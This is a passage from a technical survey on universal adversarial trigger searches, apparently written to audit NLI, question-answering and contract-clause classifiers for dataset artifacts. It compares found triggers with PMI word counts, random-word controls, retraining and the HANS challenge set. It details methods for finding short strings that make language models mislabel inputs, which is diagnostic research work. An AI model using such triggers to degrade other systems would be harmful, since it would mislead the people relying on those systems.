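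Networks also generalise from one word to another, which naive Bayes cannot do. Most of Wallace and colleagues' SNLI triggers have a very high PMI with the target label, but "adoptive", a trigger for neutral, is only at the 27th percentile. "Siblings" and "brothers", also triggers for neutral, are both above the 99th. Perhaps the model learned that family relationships suggest a neutral pair, and the embedding of "adoptive" is close enough to theirs to have the same effect. If so, the trigger reveals a shortcut that counting the word would have missed. But a low PMI could equally mean that the search has found a weakness with no basis in the data, and the trigger alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

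### Choices that decide what an audit finds

Longer triggers are usually stronger. In Wallace and colleagues' attack on positive film reviews, a one-word trigger reduced the classifier's accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. Short triggers are easier to interpret, because an auditor can look up a single word in the training data, whereas a ten-word string does not show which of its words matter. But a one-word search cannot find a pattern that takes several words, such as "There … no" in SNLI.

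The trigger's position also limits what the search can find. On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put the trigger at the start of the hypothesis, so their search could not find words that give the label away when they appear in the premise. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), which attacked a classifier for unfair clauses in terms of service, tried the beginning, middle and end of the input. A trigger that works in one position may work less well in another. In Wallace and colleagues' tests on question answering, moving a trigger from the start of a paragraph to the end raised the success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 37.4% but lowered it for "who" questions from 34.4% to 13.5%.

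The auditor also chooses the target label and the examples to attack. In the naive Bayes case the best word depends on both, because the shift compares the target with the label the model would otherwise have chosen. A model with three labels has six pairs of original and target label, and an auditor who searches only from entailment to contradiction learns little about what pushes the model towards neutral. *MINIMAL* (2021) ran the same search on artificial examples for each class instead of real ones, which could help an auditor who has the model but none of its data.

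The choice of which words to allow probably matters most. To keep ordinary praise and insults out of their film-review triggers, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using any word on a published list of sentiment words.

The list relies on human judgment to separate legitimate evidence from possible artifacts, so mistakes in that judgment affect the search. The list also hides some shortcuts. If a model relies on "awful" and ignores a "not" in front of it, a search that cannot use "awful" will miss that shortcut.

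Barring words from the search is harder in inference tasks, where the same word can be both real evidence for a label and a dataset artifact. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked a model that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Many of the best triggers were negations. Putting "none" in front of a supported claim can turn it into one that the evidence refutes, in which case the model's changed answer is correct.

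Atanasova and colleagues added a second term to the search objective instead of using a list of barred words. The term penalised triggers that changed the claim's meaning, as judged by another model. Among the three best triggers for each of six label combinations, 18 in all, the number of negations fell from eight to one. The attack also became much weaker. On supported claims, triggers meant to make the model answer "refutes" had cut its F1 score from 0.94 to 0.06. With the new term, they cut it only to 0.70. Much of the original attack's strength therefore seems to have come from changing what the claims meant.

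The new term removes many false alarms for an auditor, but on SNLI it would probably also remove "nobody", the clearest artifact in the dataset. Negation in SNLI is partly a real sign of contradiction and partly a habit of the crowd workers, and a search cannot separate the two.

### Searching for natural triggers

Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are hard to interpret, and one remedy is to make the search return ordinary phrases. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) did this by searching over the input to a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. The search adjusts those numbers to increase the classifier's loss, but keeps them close to their starting values because larger changes produce garbled text. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 random starting points and ranked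 the resulting phrases by a combination of how much they harmed the classifier's performance and how natural they were, as scored by the language model GPT-2.

On SNLI, "he was jailed" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 90% to 0.06%, and "there is no" reduced accuracy on neutral pairs from 87% to 2.5%. The second phrase exactly fits the "There … no" pattern in the training data, so an auditor who knew nothing about SNLI could guess the rule from it and check it by counting training examples. Wallace and colleagues' method, run on the same model, returned "spaceship cats zombies" for the neutral pairs, which was slightly more effective and points to a different set of artifacts.

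Natural phrases can also mislead, because a phrase that makes sense is more likely than a random string to carry real evidence about the answer. One of the triggers for positive film reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Perhaps none of its words is on a list of sentiment words, but an accident is bad news, and a reader could reasonably take the phrase as a hint of a negative review.

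Some methods of encouraging fluency do not make the results easier to read. Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text to their search for text that activates a given feature in Gemma 2 2B. Stronger penalties produced weaker results. Three people rated how well they could recognise the feature from the text, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. They gave higher ratings to text that activated the feature strongly, whether or not it was fluent. Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between naturalness and effectiveness among the 256 phrases from one of their searches.

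### Why there is no single answer

Wallace and colleagues also started their search from several random strings. They got similar final losses each time and concluded that "multiple effective triggers exist". Song and colleagues restarted the same method from 256 random strings and chose the best result, but it was no more successful than the result of the ordinary search.

Effective triggers are so common on SNLI that random sampling can find one. Song and colleagues generated 256 random three-word strings and kept the most damaging, which cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 90% to 0.4%, almost as low as with the gradient search. The gradient search made a larger difference on negative film reviews, where it reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 33% for the best random string.

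Each search follows one path and stops when no swap on its shortlist helps. Cardoso and colleagues' runs often ended with different text even when they started from the same text. The best and worst results typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation the team had on record for the feature. For the same reason, a longer trigger can work less well than a shorter one. When Song and colleagues ran Wallace and colleagues' method on positive film reviews, a five-word trigger reduced accuracy to 11%, but an eight-word trigger reduced it only to 16%. Some eight-word string is probably at least as good as the best five-word one, but the search did not find it.

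Different strings can also have nearly the same effect on a model. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for strings that would make a language model give the same responses as it gave to ordinary prompts. For "Name two ways to aerate soil." they found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". By their measure, the model's responses to this string were much closer to the original ones than its responses to "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", a paraphrase that GPT-4 had suggested. So when researchers plant a trigger in a model and test whether a search can recover it, even a string that has exactly the same effect may not be the planted one.

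It makes sense for an audit to run the search many times, with different starting words and trigger lengths, and to look for what the results have in common. Wallace and colleagues' ten contradiction triggers for SNLI include four negations, two words for sleeping, and aliens and zombies, which seldom appear in photographs. Each group suggests a rule that a person can check against the training data and then test on the model. A word that never appears in the results may still affect the model's predictions, since the search stops at the first good trigger it reaches.

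## Trigger searches on models trained on natural datasets

SNLI's contradiction triggers fall into interpretable groups, but an interpretable trigger could still be a coincidence or a word that really changes the correct answer. Researchers have tested both possibilities on datasets without planted triggers. Because they have no known triggers to check their results against, they must rely on word counts, control words and comparisons between models.

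### One word against three models

Wallace and colleagues searched for SNLI triggers on two neural networks. ESIM (the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads the premise and hypothesis in word order before comparing them. The decomposable attention model matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. Both used GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors learned from large amounts of text. The researchers did not use a third model in the search. This was a decomposable attention model with word vectors from ELMo, which change with the rest of the sentence.

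Without a trigger, all three models labelled 85–87% of the test set correctly. The search used the development set. The table gives test accuracy after adding one word to the start of each hypothesis.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | With ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
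| Entailment | sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | None | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

The trigger "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to under 1% on every model. The decomposable attention model classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. "Championship" reduced accuracy as much, but the same model classified 98.40% of the pairs as neutral. Triggers were much less effective on contradiction pairs, partly because a fixed word cannot create the word overlap that these models associate with entailment.

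The held-out model did no better than the two under attack. The five most effective trigger words for entailment pairs lowered its accuracy by an average of 90 percentage points, compared with 89 for each of the attacked models. This is a fairly mild test of transfer, because the held-out model had the same training data and the same basic design as one of the attacked models. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the triggers exploit a quirk of the GloVe vectors.

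### How well the triggers match the artifacts

To compare the triggers with SNLI's artifacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the hypotheses by its PMI with each label, then looked up ten triggers for each target label. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. "Joyously" was at the 99.78th percentile for neutral, with only about 60 words above it. All ten contradiction triggers were above the 97th percentile.

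Seven of the thirty words were below the 90th percentile. Two were neutral triggers, "adoptive" (27.23) and "underpaid" (75.24). The other five were entailment triggers, with "conspicuous" (22.10) and "environments" (30.84) the lowest. The searches for entailment triggers mostly failed, so there is little reason to expect these five words to match an artifact. A search always returns the best word it found, even if that word doesn't work as a trigger, so an auditor should check that a trigger works before trying to explain it.

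Words with high PMI for contradiction also work as triggers when no search is run. Wallace and colleagues added words with the highest PMI for contradiction to entailment pairs, and the decomposable attention model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "Tv" and "naked" are not negations, but they probably have high PMI because a worker who needed a false caption could write that the people in the photo were watching TV or had no clothes on.

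A different method gives much the same list. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports the words that mattered most to a model trained on hypotheses alone. For contradiction, they were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction but only 0.58 for entailment, which fits with the failure of the entailment triggers.

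On SNLI, an auditor can find words nearly as damaging as "nobody" without a trigger search by testing the highest-PMI words on the model. Calculating PMI requires the training data, so an auditor who has only the model can't do this.

### Finding the same words without the data

*MINIMAL* searches for triggers without using real examples. It starts with a string such as "the the the" and uses gradients to change the words until the model assigns the string to a chosen label with high confidence. It creates artificial examples of each label this way, then runs an ordinary trigger search on them. For SNLI it needed 400 artificial examples, while the usual search uses about 9,000 real ones.

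The best trigger for entailment pairs was "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy from 91% to 0.06%, the same result as in the search on real examples. In another version, the artificial examples consisted of hypotheses with no premises. The triggers were then "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", and each cut the accuracy of both ESIM and the decomposable attention model to below 1%. Since the search found these triggers without any premises, the clues must be in the hypotheses alone, as one would expect of an annotation artifact.

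The artificial examples used to find the triggers are much less informative about the artifacts than the triggers are. One example for contradiction has the hypothesis "lynched cardinals giraffes lynched lynched a mown extremist natgeo illustration". *MINIMAL* describes the words in these examples as having very high PMI with their labels, but they average only about the 70th percentile, while random words would average the 50th.

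Testing triggers on a second model helps to separate those that reflect the training data from those that exploit a peculiarity of one model. "Spacecraft" and "orangutan" both cut ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs from 88% to 12%. "Spacecraft" also cut the decomposable attention model's accuracy from about 80% to 8.4%, but "orangutan" cut it only to 75%. Both models were trained on SNLI, so "spacecraft" probably reflects something in the data, while "orangutan" looks more like a peculiarity of ESIM. An auditor with access to the training data could make the same comparison by training a second model of a different design on it.

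### What the random words subtract

Any stray word in front of a sentence may cause a model to make mistakes. Verma and Agarwal measured this effect in ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT that they trained on SNLI. They found triggers using another model, ESIM, and tested them on ELECTRA without using its internals. They then repeated the test with random words from SNLI's vocabulary, such as "diners" and "road". Finally, they trained ELECTRA further on examples containing the triggers and tested it on the triggers again.

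| Correct label | No added word | Random words | Triggers | Triggers, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23% | 71.20% | 25.78% | 90.13% |
| Neutral | 86.70% | 83.98% | 25.76% | 87.53% |
| Contradiction | 91.06% | 91.57% | 83.63% | 91.96% |

Triggers lowered the model's score on entailment pairs by 64 points, while random words lowered it by 19. The 45-point difference is a better estimate of the triggers' specific effect than the full 64 points, because the other 19 include the effects of broken grammar and of a new word unrelated to the premise.

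With random words, ELECTRA labelled most of the newly mislabelled entailment pairs as neutral, and only 7% of all the entailment pairs as contradictions. With triggers, it labelled 41% as contradictions. Most of the 45-point difference is therefore a shift towards contradiction, the label associated with "nobody" and "no" in the training data.

The subtraction is inexact. A random word may carry an artifact of its own, in which case the control removes too much. For example, 47% of the SNLI hypotheses with "diners" are neutral, where an even split would give 33%. The control also cannot remove the effect of a trigger's meaning, because "diners", unlike "nobody", is not a negation.

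A control that seems stricter is to try many random words and keep the most damaging one. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this on SNLI and found "sisters", which cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.6%. The gradient search found "mars", which cut it to 0.1%. This comparison shows how much gradients help the search, but not whether the triggers exploit artifacts. "Sisters" may well be an artifact itself, since "siblings" and "brothers" strongly predict the neutral label.

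Gradients matter more where good triggers are rare. Song and colleagues tested random strings and gradient search on contradiction pairs, 80% of which the model had labelled correctly. The best of 256 random five-word strings reduced accuracy to 53%, while "mammals tall beings interact near", a string found by gradient search, reduced it to 13%. Triggers can therefore work on contradiction pairs, but finding a strong one takes a longer string and a gradient search.

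### When a trigger changes the right answer

A model might be right to change its answer when "nobody" is added. A reader could take "nobody Some men are playing a sport" as a clumsy way of saying that nobody is playing, which would contradict the premise. On that reading, many of the 99.43% are correct answers that the experiment counts as errors.

Atanasova and colleagues made this objection in their work on fact-checking, and their attack became much weaker once they penalised changes of meaning. But some of that weakening may have come from the new search missing stronger triggers. The most damaging word in their original results, "only", cut the model's F1 score on supported claims to 0.014, while "every", one of the best triggers that the new search found, cut it to 0.637. By their similarity measure, the two words preserved the meaning of claims about equally well, so the penalty apparently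 doesn't explain why the new search missed "only".

The similarity measure is also a poor indicator of whether a sentence stays true. Adding the single word "only" before "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" makes a true sentence false. The search with the penalty still returned "never", which cut the score to 0.048.

Human judgment is a more reliable way to decide the correct label of a claim that contains a trigger. Atanasova and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 write new claims around the triggers, and people then labeled each one. The fact-checking model's F1 score was 0.87 on ordinary claims and 0.64 on 156 claims written around triggers from the search with the penalty. Because people labeled the new claims, the drop cannot be explained by triggers changing the correct label. However, the annotators often disagreed, and GPT-2's claims may have been harder for reasons unrelated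 to the triggers.

In SNLI, a trigger can change the correct label even if it is not a negation. An entailed hypothesis has to follow from the premise in full, and "championship" suggests a competition that the premise never mentions. If a reader takes the word as part of the sentence, neutral is a reasonable label. The same is true of "sad" and "scared", which also moved most entailment pairs to neutral. Almost any extra content can have this effect, which may be why random words lowered ELECTRA's accuracy by 19 points on entailment pairs but only 3 on neutral ones.

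Neutral pairs make a cleaner test. In Verma and Agarwal's study, the triggers for these pairs included "cats" and "cat", and ELECTRA labelled 74% of the altered pairs contradictions. With random words such as "road", it labelled only 10% contradictions. The labelling convention in caption-based datasets cannot account for this difference. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) notes that these datasets tend to treat the premise as a full description of the scene, so anything important that it leaves out counts as absent. By that convention, either "cats" or "road" would contradict a caption that doesn't mention it.

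Another test avoids the problem by adding a word that should not change the correct label. Arockiaraj and colleagues put "because" in front of neutral hypotheses, hoping to push the model towards entailment. The model's accuracy on them rose instead, from 88% to 96%, although the added word was not valid evidence for the neutral label. The likely explanation is that crowd workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by inventing reasons for what the photo showed. Similarly, adding "spaghetti" raised accuracy on contradiction pairs from 80% to 90%.

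As a routine check, an auditor could add a suspect word to examples that already have the label it seems to signal. If the model then makes fewer mistakes, it is relying on the word. The check would show little on a model whose accuracy is already near 100%, because there are few mistakes left to remove.

None of this shows how much of the effect of "nobody" is legitimate, because the training data make it hard for a model to separate the word's meaning from the workers' habit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations* found that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occurred only in contradictions, so a model trained on such data has no examples in which a sentence with "nobody is" is true.

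### Why retraining on the triggers proves little

Verma and Agarwal retrained ELECTRA on 6,000 examples from SNLI's training set, with triggers placed in front of half of them. The triggers then no longer harmed the model's performance, and they concluded that it had unlearned spurious correlations.

They based this on a method called inoculation by fine-tuning, which trains a model on a few of the examples it fails on. If the model then handles such examples without getting worse at the original task, the fault was probably in the training data, because the model could learn the right behaviour once it had suitable examples. ELECTRA passed this test. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by less than two points for entailment and neutral, and hardly changed for contradiction.

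But the final test used the same triggers as the retraining data. The model could have passed by learning to ignore an odd first word, while still treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction in an ordinary sentence. It could also have stopped relying on "nobody" and "cats" while still relying on "tv" and "naked". Neither change would stop the model from generally classifying a hypothesis by its words alone.

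Retraining may also have created a new clue. On all three labels, the retrained model did one to three points better with the triggers than without them, though differences this small may be noise. If each trigger appeared mostly with the label it was meant to attack, the model could have learned that an initial "nobody" means entailment. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers as uniformly distributed in the new data, which would rule this out if they mean that each trigger appeared equally often with every label.

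A better test is to run a new search on the retrained model. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this with a film-review classifier, alternating between searching for triggers and training on them for 100 rounds. Before the first round, triggers cut the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews to 3%. After the last, newly found triggers still cut it to 49%, although its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 84%. So retraining helped a good deal, but nothing like the full recovery that Verma and Agarwal saw when they tested on familiar triggers. (Some of the remaining weakness is harmless, since the search was free to use words of praise.)

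Even a new search can miss a trigger, so an auditor checking whether a model has stopped relying on "nobody" has to put the word into ordinary sentences whose correct labels are known.

### Question answering, where word counts explain less

The close match between triggers and artifacts could be specific to SNLI. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions, each paired with a paragraph. The model has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question.

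A trigger for this task has to contain the wrong answer it is meant to produce. Wallace and colleagues fixed an answer for each type of question, such as "january 2014" for "when" questions, and searched for the words to put around it. One result was "] into when since january 2014 did bani evergreen year". They put this string at the start of every paragraph paired with a "when" question, and counted a success only if the model gave exactly the fixed answer.

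To test whether word statistics could explain the triggers, they counted the words within four words of the correct answers in SQuAD. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word that comes before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the "why" trigger found by the search. But "bani" and "evergreen" never appear near the answer to a "when" question. They then built triggers from the ten highest-PMI words. They tried twenty random combinations for each question type and kept the best. The table shows success rates on BiDAF, the question-answering model used in the search.

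| Question | Fixed answer alone | With high-PMI words | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

High-PMI words helped with "who" questions but hardly at all with the others. Word order explains part of the gap between these words and the searched triggers. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words in the searched triggers, the average success rate for "when" questions dropped to 21.2%, lower than with the high-PMI words. For "where" questions it was still 34.8%, so the search had also found more effective words than PMI had. An auditor who relied on word counts would have missed most of what made these triggers work.

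The more important factor seems to be that the models look for any answer of the right type. Changing only "donald trump" to "jeff dean" in the "who" trigger still gave a success rate of 40.8%. For "where" questions, "los angeles" worked slightly better than "new york", the answer used in the search.

Wallace and colleagues then cut each question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The researchers took this as a sign that the models depend heavily on matching the type of answer to the question word. The evidence is suggestive, but "when?" has no correct answer, and a model forced to answer could reasonably choose the most prominent date. The result therefore shows how strongly the triggers suit each question type, but is weaker evidence about how the models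 treat full questions.

Even so, the search contributed more here than on SNLI, because it led to a rule about answer types that no list of words would have contained. The rule was not explicit in the triggers, though, and a researcher had to form a hypothesis and run another experiment to find it.

### Contract terms and words from earlier training

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* compared searched triggers with giveaway words on a smaller and more practical task. Its dataset has 20,417 clauses from online platforms' terms of service, and legal experts had marked about a tenth of them as unfair to the customer. The researchers fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to find the unfair clauses, then attacked it to try to make it classify those clauses as fair.

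Without a trigger, the model's score on unfair clauses was 80%. The eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" reduced it only to about 76%. They included "berlin", "android" and "organiser", which look like accidents of a small dataset. Local mutual information multiplies PMI by how often the word and label occur together, so it favours common words. Its top eight words, including "information", "payment" and "must", reduced the score to about 60%. Triggers of the same length found by search reduced it to between 13% and 23%.

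The triggers found by the search have almost nothing in common with either list. One was "testimony allows contracts opposing person tuber testify where", and most of the others also contain courtroom words such as "witness", "testify" and "admissible". Terms of service seldom discuss witnesses, so the model probably did not learn from the fine-tuning data that these words signal fairness.

LEGAL-BERT's pretraining data included court cases, so the courtroom words could reflect that earlier training. Or the model may have learned a crude rule in fine-tuning that anything unlike a typical unfair clause is fair, because nine in ten clauses are fair.

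Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* that whether triggers from earlier training can still work after fine-tuning depends on the type of fine-tuning. They searched RoBERTa, before any fine-tuning, for triggers that stopped it from filling in missing words correctly. The results included "Email Cancel Send" and "Videos Loading Replay", which are probably remnants of web pages left in the training text.

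They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks in two ways. In the first, which is close to RoBERTa's original training, the model filled a blank in a sentence such as "It was ___", and the word it chose determined the label. Sets of three five-token triggers changed 50% of its correct answers on average, compared with about 18% for random words. In the second, they added a new output layer that chose the label directly. Triggers adapted to this design changed about 9% of correct answers, compared with about 7% for random words.

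LEGAL-BERT had a new output layer of the second kind, which is some evidence that the courtroom words did not come from earlier training. The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues searched for strings that disrupted RoBERTa in general, while the contract attack searched for words that pushed a fine-tuned model towards "fair".

A more direct check would be to fine-tune the same starting model on different data and test the triggers on the result. If they still work, the contract data probably did not cause the weakness. This check matters most for models that answer in words, since their fine-tuning resembles the first kind.

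Searches on inference models have mostly used small networks such as ESIM and ELECTRA, while newer work often attacks general language models. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) trains one language model to write short phrases that make another less useful. The reward for each phrase depends only on its effect on the instruction it was written for. The researchers then insert the best phrase, unchanged, into new inputs and tasks. Unlike the 2019 search, this one does not select for phrases that work on many inputs, so any wider effect is a finding rather than a goal of the search.

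Such a phrase is only a starting point for an audit of fine-tuning. It has no target label, so an auditor can't check it against word counts for that label, and it could exploit something the model learned at any stage of training. Testing it on the model before fine-tuning would at least show whether the weakness was already there.

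## Challenge sets and the word-overlap shortcut

Trigger searches miss the word-overlap shortcut, in which a model predicts entailment because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Auditors can test for it with a challenge set, a collection of examples built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### What HANS tests

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the best-known challenge set for word overlap, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow at least one of three rules, which they called heuristics. For each rule, the table gives an example where it fails and the number of MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict it.

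| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that... | Example where this fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
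| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. A model that followed the lexical overlap rule would be right on 89% of the training pairs where the rule applies. A model may not learn much from the 261 exceptions. About half of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

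HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't solve the pairs by ruling out implausible sentences such as "The book read the student." The correct answer is either "entailment" or "not entailment", and a model that always followed the heuristics would score 100% on the "entailment" half and 0% on the "not entailment" half.

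The four models they trained on MultiNLI came close to that. All of them, including BERT, labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but in most cases scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs. BERT's score on the non-entailed pairs varied a lot by template. It got 39% right when the pairs were like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge".

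HANS is also hard for people, so low scores alone would be weak evidence of a shortcut. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas almost all the models' mistakes were labeling non-entailed pairs as entailed. That imbalance is the paper's best evidence that the models relied on word overlap.

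### Where newer models stand

Better pretraining helps, even with the same fine-tuning data. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall, hardly better than answering "entailment" every time, while RoBERTa scored 74%.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested general language models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, with instructions but no further training. Each cell below shows accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

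| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |

GPT-4 had no trouble with lexical overlap but still made mistakes on the two narrower heuristics. Llama 2 13B behaved much like the 2019 models. Mistral 7B erred in the opposite direction, rejecting about half of the valid entailments, so its high scores on the other pairs are weak evidence that it understood them.

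Adding three MultiNLI examples to the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 2 70B on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 41% to 4%. Three examples are very few to learn MultiNLI's shortcut from, so they may simply have made the model more inclined to answer "entailment".

By 2026, some fairly small models could handle these pairs. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The two with fewer than a billion parameters did well on lexical overlap pairs (81–99%) and subsequence pairs (85–87%), but got only 16–21% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right. The five models with about three billion parameters or more avoided this failure. The sample was small, with 300 pairs, 86 of them constituent pairs.

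A good score on HANS doesn't mean that a model handles sentence structure well in general. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about plausible sentences at the sixth level of complexity, Claude answered 18% correctly without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it. Those sentences are much more complex than anything in HANS, and newer models may do better.

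### Why a fixed string misses overlap

Define a pair's overlap as the share of the different words in the hypothesis that also occur in the premise. If the hypothesis has n different words and k of them are in the premise, the overlap is k/n. Adding a trigger of m new words, j of which are in the premise, changes it to

(k + j) / (n + m)

The value of j depends on the premise, but the trigger is the same for every premise. For most premises and most unusual words, j is zero and the overlap falls.

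Two contradictions from SNLI illustrate this. One pairs the caption about the woman selling bamboo sticks with the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The other pairs the premise "A person dressed in red and black outside a cracked wall" with the hypothesis "a person in red and black falling through the ionosphere".

| Added to the hypothesis | Bamboo seller | Person in red and black |
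|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/11 = 27% | 6/10 = 60% |
| "nobody" | 3/12 = 25% | 6/11 = 55% |
| "men" | 4/12 = 33% | 6/11 = 55% |
| "wall" | 3/12 = 25% | 7/11 = 64% |
| "and", then the whole premise | 12/21 = 57% | 10/14 = 71% |

Adding "men" raises the word overlap of one pair and lowers that of the other, and adding "wall" does the reverse. Only the text added in the last row raises both overlaps by much, and it differs between the pairs, so it is not a fixed string.

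A very common word such as "in" will match many premises, so Wallace and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that triggers cannot increase overlap for a particular example. But one match adds only a few percentage points, and few words appear in most captions, so a longer trigger would soon include words that many premises lack.

A trigger search misses many relations between the parts of an input, but only those that need different text for each input, such as repeating the premise's words. Ravuru and Srivastava found, for example, that a MultiNLI hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as its premise tends to be neutral. This is also a relation between the two sentences, but a long enough trigger would produce it in almost every pair, whatever words the trigger contains.

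A fixed string can still test whether a model relies on overlap by lowering it. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test that added "and true is true" to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses. The addition is always true, so the correct label stays the same, but the overlap falls. If a model then stops predicting entailment, it may have been relying on overlap.

The extra text may also have distracted the model. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. These phrases add negation as well as lowering word overlap. Phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", repeated five times at various positions, lowered accuracy to 67%. So odd extra text can lower accuracy even without negation, and a drop in accuracy alone doesn't identify the shortcut.

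### Why contradictions rarely become entailments

Word overlap may explain why Wallace and colleagues mostly failed to find triggers that push other pairs to entailment. Their best triggers for contradictions pushed the model towards neutral instead. "Joyously", for example, raised the share of contradictions that the decomposable attention model labelled neutral from 10% to 29% and cut the share it labelled entailment from 5% to 0.03%.

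Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment only when word overlap is high, and a trigger can't create that overlap. HANS only partly supports this explanation. It shows that models trained on MultiNLI predict entailment when overlap is high, but the explanation depends on models trained on SNLI avoiding entailment when overlap is low. HANS can't test that because every word in its hypotheses also appears in the premise.

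Verma and Agarwal explain the mild effect of triggers on contradictions differently. They argue that contradictions already contain many words that give the label away, and that one added word can't outweigh them. They counted the five words most associated with each label and found 312 occurrences for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

Those five words can't fully explain why contradictions resist triggers. They appear in at most 312 contradictions, which is under a tenth of the roughly 3,300 in SNLI's development set, or under a third of a sample of 1,000. If only pairs with these words resisted triggers, most contradictions would have been easy to flip, yet ELECTRA still labelled 84% of them correctly. The explanation also needs many weaker clues, which is plausible because hypothesis-only classifiers seem to depend on such clues too.

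There is also a simpler possibility, which is that the models are partly right. As with "championship", extra content can make neutral the right label for an entailed pair. But if the premise rules out "a man is playing", it also rules out "a man is playing joyously". Extra content can therefore move the correct label from entailment to neutral, or from either of these to contradiction, but not back. (A word such as "not" can reverse a claim instead of adding to it, so this is only a tendency.)

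The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Neutral to entailment | Contradiction to neutral | Premise copied into a contradicted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap shortcut | Hard | No special difficulty | More answers of "entailment" |
| Giveaway words | Easier than from contradiction | Hard | Little change |
| Extra content only strengthens a claim | Hard | Hard | Little change |

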